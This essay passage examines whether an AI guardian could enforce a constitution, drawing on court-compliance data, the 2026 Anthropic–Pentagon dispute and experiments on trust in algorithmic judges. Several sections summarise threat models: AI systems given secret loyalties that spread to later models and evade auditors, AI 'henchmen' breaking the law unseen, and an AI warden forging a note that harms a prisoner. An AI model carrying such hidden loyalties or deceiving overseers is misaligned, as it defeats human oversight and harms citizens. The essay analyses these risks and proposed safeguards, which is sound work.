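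But an AI that guards a liberal constitution could not use all of these defenses. If the constitution protects privacy and free speech, a guardian that watched everybody or suppressed troublesome ideas would violate the rules it was built to enforce. A guardian that respected those rights would be easier to attack, so it would have more need of people willing to defend it.

The argument is also about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues consider the claims about storing values and resisting attack solid, but are less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended goals and keep them from changing. If the founders got the goals slightly wrong, all the copies would preserve the mistake.

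### Who would have to agree

Finnveden and colleagues claim that the institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. This is a large condition, because it assumes away the problem courts face when the people with soldiers and money don't want to be bound. A guardian that met the condition would already have a great deal of support, though perhaps more from governments than from the public.

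Governments might have reasons to agree to an AI guardian even if voters were indifferent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about values could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise, since each side could trust that the other would not break it. This resembles Ginsburg's insurance model, and in one respect a guardian would be better insurance than a court, because rival parties could help design it before knowing which of them would govern. Poland's Law and Justice party, by contrast, had little reason to trust a tribunal whose judges its opponents had appointed.

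On the other hand, a party that disliked a permanent guardian's decisions couldn't wait for it to be replaced, the way parties can wait for judges to retire. The harm from a bad design, A in Ginsburg's inequality, could therefore be much larger. Politicians who were unsure what the guardian would do might reject it even if they expected to lose the next election.

The founders of an AI guardian would not have to decide everything at once. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could start out secure enough to last a few decades and become more secure over time. In those first decades, though, the guardian would still depend on people who could stop it.

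### Switching it off, rewriting it or taking it over

A government could switch off a guardian if it controlled the buildings, the power supply or the networks. Spare copies would offer limited protection, because the guardian's power would come from its connection to payment systems, permits and perhaps weapons, which a copy in storage would lack. A treasury could also move its payments to a system the guardian did not control. Copies kept abroad would be safer from the government at home, but would give a foreign government power over the constitution.

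Public support could make a real difference if someone tried to disconnect the guardian. Everyone would probably notice if it went silent, so p would be close to 1, and its silence would be the kind of clear signal that Weingast thinks citizens need to act together. Engineers could refuse to disconnect it and other workers could strike, but only while people still did those jobs. A guardian that had replaced human staff to stop them from resisting its rulings would also have removed many of the people who could resist an attack on it.

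Rewriting the guardian would be less conspicuous. Governments in Hungary and Poland captured their constitutional courts mainly by changing the rules and choosing the judges. A guardian has no judges to replace, but someone has to be able to amend its constitution, and Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to stay open to changes from sources such as democratic voting. A party with a two-thirds majority, like Fidesz in 2010, might then amend the constitution lawfully and have the guardian enforce the new version against everyone else. Only voters could prevent that, by giving the party fewer seats. Making amendment impossible would protect the constitution from such a party but also stop everyone else from correcting it.

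Software updates could change the guardian's rulings even less noticeably. The guardian would need security fixes, new hardware and eventually new models, and a small change in its training could be enough to alter how it ruled. Voters would be no more likely to notice this than the extra 0.30 marks per vote in Germany's party-funding law. Comparing each new version with the original might reveal the change without the public's help, provided the people making the change did not also control the comparison.

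Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) shows how someone might take control of an AI guardian without shutting it down. It warns that the head of an AI company could give AI systems a secret loyalty to one person. If AIs were doing most of the company's research by then, they could build the same loyalty into later generations without any other human knowing. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty because they had weaker AI or too little access to the company's systems. Someone far better at hacking than everyone else might also seize systems that were sound when the government bought them.

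If someone secretly took control of an AI guardian, public loyalty would offer little protection and might make the takeover worse. People would see a trusted guardian issuing rulings as usual. Some rulings would favor whoever controlled it, but loyal citizens are used to accepting rulings they dislike. In a court taken over this way, at least some of the judges and clerks would probably know that something was wrong and might say so.

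The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* depend mostly on experts and institutions. They include audits for secret loyalties, security that holds even against a company's own senior executives, and buying military AI from several suppliers. A state could likewise have three companies build separate guardians and let a ruling take effect only if two of them agreed. This would help only if the three could fail independently, because guardians trained with the same compromised tools could all have the same secret loyalty.

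### A government that rejected a veto

In 2026 the US government had a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not safe or reliable enough for these uses.

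The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain if it did not give in by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to make the department obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution".

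Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. A week later, a senior official announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a different law, which Lin's ruling did not cover, so the announcement did not necessarily defy her.

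On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that other designation by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation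 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The government has good arguments. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan properly if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses of it. Voters can remove a president, but they did not choose Anthropic. At the appeals hearing, the company's lawyer replied that the department was free to buy something else and did not need to damage Anthropic's reputation (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

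Claude was far from a constitutional guardian. The two disputed limits came from a private company's policy, not a constitution or a vote. Anthropic also could not enforce them. The Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual, and that the company could not directly see how the department used Claude or technically block a forbidden use. The department could also turn to other suppliers, whereas a country would probably have only one guardian. The two court rulings do not show whether any voters turned against the administration over the dispute.

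The case shows a government going to great lengths to remove a limit that the supplier could not even enforce. A guardian able to stop military operations would presumably provoke a stronger reaction. The case also suggests that an AI system's usefulness protects the system more than the limits on it. The department wanted Claude's abilities without the restrictions, and it kept negotiating with Anthropic even after the designation. A guardian that also ran the payment system might be too useful to switch off, which would give the government more reason to rewrite it.

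### What courts lose when officials are software

Courts rely partly on agency managers and government lawyers who will not help their superiors disobey a ruling. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to him. They do not expect this to happen by default, since governments would be under pressure to make AI follow the law. But they describe how it might happen in a crisis, if a military hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict.

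Rozenshtein (2025), a former Justice Department attorney, makes a similar argument about civilian agencies in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. The US executive branch has nearly three million employees, and no president can keep track of what they all do. Employees delay instructions, misread them or never hear about them. A president could train an AI on his speeches, orders and social media posts, and have it check every memo and recommendation in the government against his likely wishes. Rozenshtein says much of this is possible with existing technology. He asks whether the friction that presidents complain about helps protect the country from tyranny.

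Bureaucratic delay does not always help courts. Customs officials who are slow to follow a president's instructions may be just as slow to refund an unlawful tariff. A president who wanted to comply with a ruling could do so faster with AI staff, but the danger arises when he does not want to.

Losing human staff would also make disobedience harder to detect. With B at 4 and C at 10, a government obeys if employees might leak the story and p is 0.6. If AI staff keep the secret, p falls to 0.3 and the government disobeys, even if the public is as loyal to the court as before.

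*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls AI agents that would break the law for their superiors "AI henchmen". A henchman cares about the law only because its superior might get into trouble. It would disobey a court whenever its superior stood to gain more than he risked, in effect applying Vanberg's condition to every order. It would not feel the embarrassment that Parrillo thinks makes agency officials comply, and it could not go to prison. A judge could order the superior to keep the agent within the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the agent would still break the law if it could do so without exposing him to a contempt finding.

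They illustrate the problem with a state prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight. The warden, angry with him, forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI, there may be nobody to sue, because the AI does not count as a person under the relevant statute, the medical staff were deceived, and in some states the government itself is immune.

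### Software that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only AI agents designed to obey the law in such roles. These agents would serve their superiors loyally but refuse illegal orders, much as soldiers must refuse some unlawful orders. AI systems can already read laws and reason about them, so designers would not have to translate every statute into code. The agents could look up court decisions and consult lawyers in difficult cases. The law would bar agents from sensitive government jobs until they had proved reliable, as it bars some people with criminal convictions.

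O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a ban on government AI agents would be wise, because citizens would miss out on better services, rival countries might use such agents anyway, and officials may need AI to supervise other AI. A ban would be simpler, though, and they do not rule it out in every case.

Law-following AI agents would be a middle course between a court that depends on human officials to enforce its rulings and a guardian that enforces its own. If such agents had run the customs system in February 2026, they might have stopped collecting the emergency tariffs as soon as the Supreme Court ruled, without waiting for the president's order. They would be especially useful against clear but hidden violations, which voters seldom hear about. An agent told to keep quietly enforcing a law that a court had struck down would recognize the violation and refuse, whether or not the public was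 watching.

AI agents that refuse illegal orders would do less about evasion that is arguably lawful. When the president replaced the emergency tariffs with a new tariff under the Trade Act of 1974, an agent would have had to decide whether that statute gave him the power. If it carried out any order with a plausible legal defense, clever lawyers could get it to carry out most policies, but an agent that refused whenever it had doubts would be acting as a judge. Davidson and colleagues add that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to go along with a coup. Refusal also has little effect when the government breaks the law by doing nothing, such as when an official never orders a refund that the law requires, because there is no illegal order to refuse.

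Rozenshtein lists law-following AI among the possible remedies for presidential power but says people still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. Congress could require agencies to use such agents, but a president could veto the bill, interpret the requirement narrowly or classify the systems so that outsiders could not check them. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that today's training methods cannot guarantee an AI will follow the law, even when its developers want it to.

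Much would therefore depend on who chose the agents and on what terms. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" and law-following AI both call for a system that does whatever the law allows, but the department would decide what that is in the first case and the agent would in the second. Hegseth wanted suppliers with no veto over the department, and an agent that could refuse an order on its own judgment would have a veto. To keep such agents in government, voters would have to care about the terms on which officials buy software before they had heard of any agent refusing an order.

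## Would people support an AI guardian, and would it weaken their own vigilance?

Voters can protect an AI guardian only if enough of them want to keep it. Nobody has measured diffuse support for one, because none exists, but researchers have studied how people react when an algorithm punishes, sentences or refuses somebody. These experiments cover ordinary cases, such as bail or a place in daycare, and none measures support for giving an AI the far greater power to veto an elected government's decisions. Even if a guardian is popular, citizens who trust it to stop every violation may stop looking for violations themselves.

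### Punishment by a person or a computer

Some people who expect a penalty prefer to have a machine impose it. In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), groups of five played a game for money over twenty rounds. In each round, four members received 200 points each and decided how much to put into a common project. Each of the four then received half of the project's total. Anyone who put in less than 200 had to accept a penalty, and chose whether the computer or the fifth member would impose it. The analysis covers 1,761 contribution decisions, which implies roughly 90 contributors.

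In one version, a table fixed the penalty. In another, there were two possible penalties, so someone who had contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked one at random, while the human punisher could choose. People who had broken the rule by a wide margin preferred the computer when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. They generally considered human and computer penalties equally fair, but thought a mild penalty was fairer when a person had chosen it.

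People may have given the human credit for mercy, or they may have disliked having a computer toss a coin. If machines get less credit for welcome decisions, a guardian would build loyalty more slowly than a court. In the earlier illustration of positivity bias, a court's support grew if people liked more than a third of its rulings. If a welcome ruling from a machine added one point instead of two, people would have to like more than half of the guardian's rulings for its support to grow.

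### Judges who rely on AI

Americans think less of a judge who leaves the decision to AI. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 people online, with about equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White respondents. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentence. They then answered questions about legitimacy and picked words, such as "honesty" or "biased", that fitted what they had read:

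| How the judge decided | Legitimacy (1 to 5) | Score for words chosen (higher is more favorable) |
|---|---|---|
| Own expertise | 3.32 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and an AI tool | 3.24 | 5.59 |
| AI tool only | 3.14 | 1.41 |

The word score fell about three times as much as legitimacy did, relative to how much people's answers varied. This may be because most of the legitimacy questions were about judges in general, and people can infer little about other judges from one judge's reliance on AI. People may therefore still respect courts when they dislike a particular judge, but a new AI guardian would start without that respect.

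Black respondents rated judges' legitimacy higher overall (3.30) than White (3.21) or Hispanic (3.19) respondents did. The effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race, so these ratings don't support Fine and colleagues' suggestion that communities that have experienced bias in the courts are more open to AI.

People who thought judges trusted AI also tended to trust it more themselves. For each additional point of trust they attributed to judges, their own trust was about .38 points higher among White respondents and .64 among Black respondents. This is only a correlation, but it suggests an AI guardian might gain support if a respected court endorsed it.

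### A hearing before an algorithm

Earlier studies also found that people prefer human judges. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, by Yalcin and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,822 participants. The participants recognized that an algorithm would be faster and cheaper, but they trusted human judges more. Their trust in algorithms was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked whether better procedures could reduce this preference. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about a man who lost a dispute over a damaged camera, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was either easy or impossible to follow. In the algorithm's hearing, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed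 his words.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure .47 points less fair than the human judge's. A hearing raised the rating by .30 points and understandable reasoning by .31. In the second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was .58, and a hearing and understandable reasoning each added .29. People therefore considered an algorithm that offered both no less fair than a human judge who offered neither, although a human judge who also offered both would still have an advantage.

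Chen and colleagues also estimated why people considered the algorithm less fair. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent, the belief that it did not understand the defendant for 12 percent, and the feeling that the defendant had no voice for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on assumptions that the experiment could not test, but they suggest that people might accept algorithms that had proved accurate.

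A constitutional guardian would find it harder to show that it was accurate. A court can partly check predictions about bail by seeing whether the people it releases come back for trial. Nobody can check in the same way whether a ban on religious symbols violates freedom of religion, because people disagree about the right answer. A guardian could show that it was consistent, or that it agreed with past judgments, but someone who thought those judgments were wrong would not see this as accuracy.

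A hearing also does less for people who are not parties to a case. The man in the experiment had a chance to speak about his own bail, but a ruling on tariffs affects millions of people. An AI could read a submission from every citizen, which no court could do, but these experiments don't show whether people would feel that it had listened to them.

### Reasons that people can follow

Explainability, meaning openness about how a court or an AI reaches its decisions, may matter more for a machine than for a person. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three official letters refusing a refugee's transfer to another city, a daycare place and a place on a master's course. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave no reasons, some cited rules, and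 others explained the individual case.

When the letters gave no individual reasons, people rated automated decisions at least .47 points less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to .17 when the letter explained what had caused the refusal, for example that the daycare centers the mother had chosen were full. It was .21 when the letter explained what would have changed the outcome, such as applying to centers farther away. Individual reasons made human decisions seem fairer too, but they helped automated decisions more.

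Even an empty explanation, that the decision followed "the applicable regulations", raised fairness ratings by .39 for officials' decisions and .30 for automated ones. An AI that writes persuasively could therefore win support for rulings that do not deserve it. It might also give reasons that differ from what produced the ruling. The researchers wrote all the explanations in this experiment, so it did not test whether an AI can report its own reasons accurately.

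Constitutional rulings are also harder to explain. In the American experiments, an understandable decision followed a flowchart that showed anyone how much each factor mattered. A flowchart cannot settle how much equality a tax system must provide. The guardian would have to give arguments, as judges do, and citizens would have to decide whether those arguments were convincing.

Human involvement may increase public support more than explanations do. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) studied policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated fully automated decisions as the least fair and machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as the fairest. A guardian that advised human judges might therefore earn more support than one that enforced its own rulings, but officials would still have to carry out the rulings.

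### What could make people loyal to an AI

Fair treatment in a single case is one possible source of loyalty, and symbols that people associate with fairness, such as a robe or a gavel, are another. Few people associate a data center with fairness in that way. A government could put an AI guardian in a marble building, but the symbols might backfire, as they did in the American experiment among people with little loyalty to the Supreme Court.

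The habit of supporting an AI guardian would take time to develop. The guardian would start without the long history that seems to help older courts, and its software would keep changing. A court remains the same institution when a judge retires, but people might not see an AI guardian as the same institution after a new model replaces the old one. They are also used to replacing software they don't like. Someone who would be alarmed by a proposal to abolish the Supreme Court over unpopular decisions might see switching to another AI guardian as an upgrade.

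Perceived independence looks more promising. An AI has no party membership, wealthy friends or hopes of promotion, so people would find it harder to dismiss its rulings as politics. It is also easier to test for bias. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by Chen and colleagues, points out that you can't reliably ask a human judge to decide the same case twice with a defendant of a different race. Researchers could give an AI guardian thousands of pairs of cases that differed only in which party was in power, and publish the results.

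But even an AI that treats both parties equally has values of its own. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment that gave four language models moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever that diverted a runaway trolley. In two other versions, which involved pushing someone off a bridge or letting a patient die, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models usually chose to save the five. When the models were told which moral theory to follow, Gemini largely complied, but Llama hardly changed, and Claude was difficult to persuade to follow utilitarianism, which favors the greatest total benefit.

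Political parties would therefore have reason to fight over which model became the guardian, as they do over judicial appointments. Engel also notes that private companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, develop the leading models. A German government would struggle to present a guardian built in California as an expression of German constitutional values. Tests for bias would not resolve these concerns either, because a model with a secret loyalty might behave well until it faced a real case.

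### What reliance on judges does to citizens

If a guardian overcame these problems and people came to trust it, they might leave protecting the constitution to it. The American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer raised a similar concern about judges in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893). He argued that courts should strike down a law only when it is unconstitutional beyond reasonable dispute, partly because legislators who rely on judges tend to ask whether a law is permissible instead of whether it is just.

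In his 1901 biography of John Marshall, Thayer extended this argument to citizens. He wrote that turning to the courts too easily tends to "dwarf the political capacity of the people", because they lose the experience of fighting a question out and correcting their own mistakes.

A guardian that never failed to act would take this much further. Courts are slow, rule only on cases that people bring, and sometimes make mistakes, so legislators and voters still have reasons to care about the constitution. If a guardian blocked every unconstitutional act within seconds, a legislator could vote for a doubtful bill without reading it. Voters would have little reason to ask candidates about civil liberties, and organizations that defend those liberties would struggle to raise money.

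Their donors might reasonably lose interest. Suppose investigating a possible violation costs an organization 1, and exposing a violation that would otherwise stand is worth 20. If one investigation in ten finds such a violation, the average benefit is 2, so investigating is worthwhile. If the guardian reduces this to one in a thousand, the average benefit falls to 0.02, which is less than the cost. The organization would close because the guardian was working well, and would be gone if the guardian later stopped working.

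Research on automation provides some evidence for this. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while they did other tasks. Participants caught fewer of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. People could be similarly tempted to stop checking an AI guardian that nearly always works, though defending a constitution is very different from monitoring a screen.

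Experience with strong courts is more encouraging. Israel's Supreme Court had long been assertive, yet Israelis protested for months in 2023 to defend it. German lawmakers regularly raise constitutional objections in parliament even though a powerful court will review their laws. Thayer might have replied that these lawmakers are predicting what the court will allow, which is the habit he criticized. The Israeli protesters also knew that their court could not defend itself. People might be less willing to protest for an AI guardian that seemed able to defend itself.

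### Politicians who expect a rescue

Politicians may also become more reckless. Fox and Stephenson (2011), in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, showed mathematically how a court can encourage them to propose bad policies. In their model, a politician chooses between a normal policy, which is usually right, and a drastic one, which is occasionally necessary. Only a capable politician knows which one the situation requires. Voters decide whether to re-elect the politician after seeing which policy the politician proposed and how the court ruled, but before seeing how well the policy works.

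If incapable politicians always played safe, voters would take any drastic proposal as a sign of ability. An incapable politician can therefore gain votes by posturing, that is, proposing something drastic to look competent. The politician also cares about results, which provides some restraint because a drastic policy will probably turn out badly. But if a court strikes the policy down, the politician can get credit for boldness without the bad results.

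Ward and Gabel, in *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, extend the model to ask whether it matters when the court acts. In their version, a policy runs for two periods, and each period in which it is the right one is worth 1 to the politician. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the normal policy is right 70 percent of the time, and that winning re-election is also worth 1. An incapable politician who proposes the drastic policy faces these results:

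| What the court does | Expected value of the policy | Gain in the chance of re-election needed to make posturing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the drastic policy stand | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 80 percentage points |
| Replaces it after one period | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | 40 percentage points |
| Replaces it before it takes effect | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | Any gain at all |

The normal policy would also be worth 1.4, so a politician who expects the court to act in advance gives up nothing by posturing. The numbers in the last column assume that the politician values policy and re-election equally. Ward and Gabel find that reviewing a law after it takes effect never leads to more posturing than reviewing it beforehand, and often leads to less.

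A self-executing guardian that blocks measures immediately is like a court that reviews every law in advance, but with more certainty. A party could win approval by voting to close a hated newspaper without facing the consequences, because the order would never take effect. Voters would also find it harder to tell which politicians are serious.

The model may not fit a guardian perfectly, however. It assumes that the judge is worse at identifying the right policy than someone who always bets on the normal one, so voters learn little about a politician's ability from a ruling. If voters trusted the guardian and thought that only incompetent politicians proposed measures it would block, politicians would lose votes by posturing. But a guardian would rule on whether a measure was constitutional, not whether it was wise, and supporters might admire a politician for trying to pass it.

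Blocking bad measures early also prevents harm. Ward and Gabel find that voters do better with review in advance when politicians care mainly about re-election, because these politicians will posture anyway. Review afterward is better when politicians care a lot about results, since fear of bad results makes them more careful. A guardian could imitate review afterward by letting some measures run for a while before blocking them. That might be acceptable for a tax the government can refund, but not for an execution or a rigged election. No one has tested either model on how much real politicians posture, so the size of the problem is unknown.

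### Rules that people see enforced

Reliable enforcement might instead strengthen people's commitment to the constitution. Engel points out that when many people get away with breaking a rule, others become less willing to follow it, and cites experimental evidence that people tend to follow rules if others do. If officials saw that nobody could violate the constitution successfully, they might stop trying and come to regard its limits as normal. Citizens might also respect the rules more if they never saw powerful people get away with breaking them.

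But people who follow a rule won't necessarily defend it. A driver may obey every speed limit because cameras are everywhere and still do nothing if the government turns the cameras off. The experimental evidence is about whether people follow rules themselves, so it is more relevant to how officials would behave under a guardian than to whether citizens would protect it.

Trust based on reliability could also be fragile. Engel notes that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build, and that transparency can harm an institution by publicizing its occasional mistakes. A guardian with a nearly perfect record might lose a lot of support over one obvious error, whereas people already expect judges to make mistakes.

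A guardian that prevented violations quietly might never win much public loyalty. If software blocked an unlawful payment and nobody outside the treasury found out, the guardian would get no credit. It could instead announce each violation, name the official responsible and explain its reasons. This would give citizens something to argue about and keep them familiar with the constitution, although politicians could also use the announcements to posture for publicity.

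### Letting the public write the instructions

Citizens might stay more involved if they helped decide how the guardian should interpret the constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) similarly argues that ordinary citizens should help write the principles that govern AI systems in general, because public authorship would give those principles authority. "AI courts" would then apply these principles to concrete disputes, and developers would use the resulting case law to train their systems.

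A small experiment in 2023 shows what the first step might look like. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. A country designing a guardian would face a harder task, because its citizens would be deciding how the guardian should interpret an existing constitution. The constitution would no longer protect minorities from a majority that could rewrite the guardian's instructions whenever it liked, but later generations would have no say in those instructions if nobody could revise them.

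Taking part may also produce loyalty mainly among people who get what they want. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money and owed 30 percent of it in tax, which went to charitable or other organizations. Participants would pay for more influence over which organizations received the money, and those with more influence paid their taxes more honestly. But most expected others to choose recipients they also found acceptable, so the experimenters concluded that participants valued influence largely as a way to get their preferred outcome. In a country of millions, each citizen's influence on a guardian would be tiny, and those on the losing side might feel little attachment to the result.

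Abiri's AI courts may therefore do more to keep people vigilant than the original drafting would. If randomly selected citizens regularly heard difficult cases and could correct the guardian's interpretations, many people would gain some of the experience that Thayer feared they would lose. Parliament would have to decide whether the guardian should wait for the citizens' decision, which would slow it down, or act first and let them overrule it later.

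Whether people accept an AI guardian may also depend on what it decides. They might let it check whether a tariff has a legal basis, which looks like a routine task, at least when the law is clear. But the same people might refuse to let it decide what equality requires and stop an elected government that disagrees, since that is part of governing. The existing experiments, on bail, daycare and damaged cameras, don't show how many people would refuse.

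## What happens when support and enforcement come apart

A court can have public support in principle and still fail to get its orders carried out. Someone with enough force can also impose a court's orders on people who reject them. Both have happened in the United States, and an AI guardian could end up in either position.

### Backed in principle, disobeyed in practice

In the May 2026 survey by States United Democracy Center, 52 percent of Americans strongly agreed that President Trump should respect court rulings against his administration. By then judges had repeatedly found that the administration was violating their orders. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) describes an Associated Press review of the administration's first 15 months. District judges, who hear federal cases first, found violations in at least 31 lawsuits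 over policies such as mass layoffs, spending cuts and deportations. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents seven. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in a full term of any other recent administration, including Trump's first.

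The review counted immigration detention cases separately. Detainees can ask a judge for a writ of habeas corpus, which makes the government justify holding them. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) describes a database of habeas cases in which a judge had found a violation. In 143 of the 300 cases the government missed a filing deadline, sometimes by only an hour. In 110 it released a detainee late, and in eight it deported someone despite an order not to. Within a week the count had passed 350, according to *Katherine Pompilio on Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* (Roberts, Pompilio and Patja, 2026).

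These totals depend on who keeps records. Minnesota accounts for 199 of the 300 cases, partly because of a large immigration operation there and partly because its chief judge, Patrick Schiltz, published lists of cases. His first list named nearly 100, which he later cut to 66 before adding 77 more, according to Reason (2026). Counts that include judges' suspicions tend to be higher. The Independent's *What order?* reports an earlier *Washington Post* analysis that found judges had accused the administration of resisting orders in 57 of 165 cases, or about a third.

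Some violations look more like disorganization than defiance. Pompilio and Wittes think the Minnesota operation created more court cases than government lawyers could handle, though they find explanations for errors less believable when the same errors recur in hundreds of cases. Lotz reports that officials blamed "communication errors" in the case of the asylum seeker whom the government deported twice, and said they had learned of the second deportation from an email by his lawyers. Fear of voters cannot prevent mistakes the way it can deter deliberate choices, but it could still influence how many people a government tries to detain before it has the staff to obey the resulting orders.

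In nearly all the habeas cases, judges eventually got the government to comply. But they rarely punished anyone and usually did not even identify the officials responsible. The policy lawsuits went better for the administration. It backed down in about a third of the 31, and in 15 a higher court allowed the policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both.

The administration's defenders see those 15 cases as proof that the district judges were wrong. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told the Associated Press that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in one such case in June 2025, wrote that the Supreme Court was rewarding noncompliance. A successful appeal may show that an order was mistaken, but not that officials were free to ignore it in the meantime. Schiltz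 said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) may challenge any order but must follow it "unless and until" a court overturns it (quoted in Reason, 2026).

### How judges adapt

District judges have responded by watching the government more closely. In January 2026, a Minnesota judge ordered ICE to release Alberto Castaneda Mondragon, who was in a hospital with a fractured skull, tied to his bed and guarded by agents. The government had three days to confirm the release and missed the deadline. Two days later, the judge gave it one hour to promise that Castaneda Mondragon would be free or explain why officials should not be held in contempt. The government sent two letters that day, which apparently satisfied the judge. Such close supervision can work for one patient, but it takes a great deal of a judge's time and works only if someone tells the judge about the missed deadline.

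The Supreme Court can protect itself by avoiding confrontation. For *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (2009), the political scientist Tom Clark collected the court-curbing bills that members of Congress proposed between 1877 and 2006. He found that the Court struck down fewer federal laws when Congress was more hostile to it. Few of these bills pass, so the justices can't be reacting only to the danger that one will. Drawing on interviews with justices and their former clerks, Clark argues that the justices treat such bills as a sign that the public is losing patience with the Court.

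If so, public opinion restrains the Court even when Congress only makes threats. But Clark's evidence is a correlation over many decades, and periods when Congress is hostile may differ in other ways, such as which laws people challenge. The evidence also concerns threats from Congress rather than the risk that a president will disobey.

In a May 2026 poll, 57 percent of Americans thought the Court was going out of its way to avoid rulings Trump might refuse to obey (Marquette Law School, 2026). The share and the gap between the parties were similar in Marquette's July survey. The poll doesn't show whether this suspicion is correct, and the Court had already ruled against Trump on tariffs. But even a mistaken suspicion can do damage. In Stephenson's account, voters learn from a court's rulings whether a policy is likely to be bad for them. If they think the justices are afraid of the president,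 they learn very little from a ruling in his favor.

A court can also say that something is unlawful without stopping it. *Trump keeps losing in court* (Jouvenal, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Supreme Court ended a lawsuit against the president's new White House ballroom on a technicality, although Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the project was "likely unlawful". This doesn't prove that Roberts feared defiance.

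### A guardian that officials ignore

An AI guardian that relied on human officials could have the same trouble even if it were as popular as any court. It would probably be better than a court at discovering violations. Pompilio and Wittes used Anthropic's Claude to write programs that searched federal court records across the country for likely cases, which human analysts then checked. But some of the violations in New Jersey do not appear in the case records and were discovered only because a judge made the government list its own failures. A guardian would therefore need access to detention records as well as court files.

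Finding violations faster would not get them corrected faster, though. A guardian might issue thousands of orders a day to agencies with no more lawyers and clerks than before. Even officials who wanted to obey could then fall behind, as some apparently did in Minnesota.

The guardian's designers would also have to decide whether it should take likely defiance into account when it rules, as judges do. Suppose it finds 100 unconstitutional measures and expects the government to comply with rulings against 70 of them. If it rules against all 100, citizens will see officials ignore 30 rulings and may come to think this is normal. If it rules against only 70, officials will obey every ruling, but the guardian will have approved 30 measures it considers unconstitutional.

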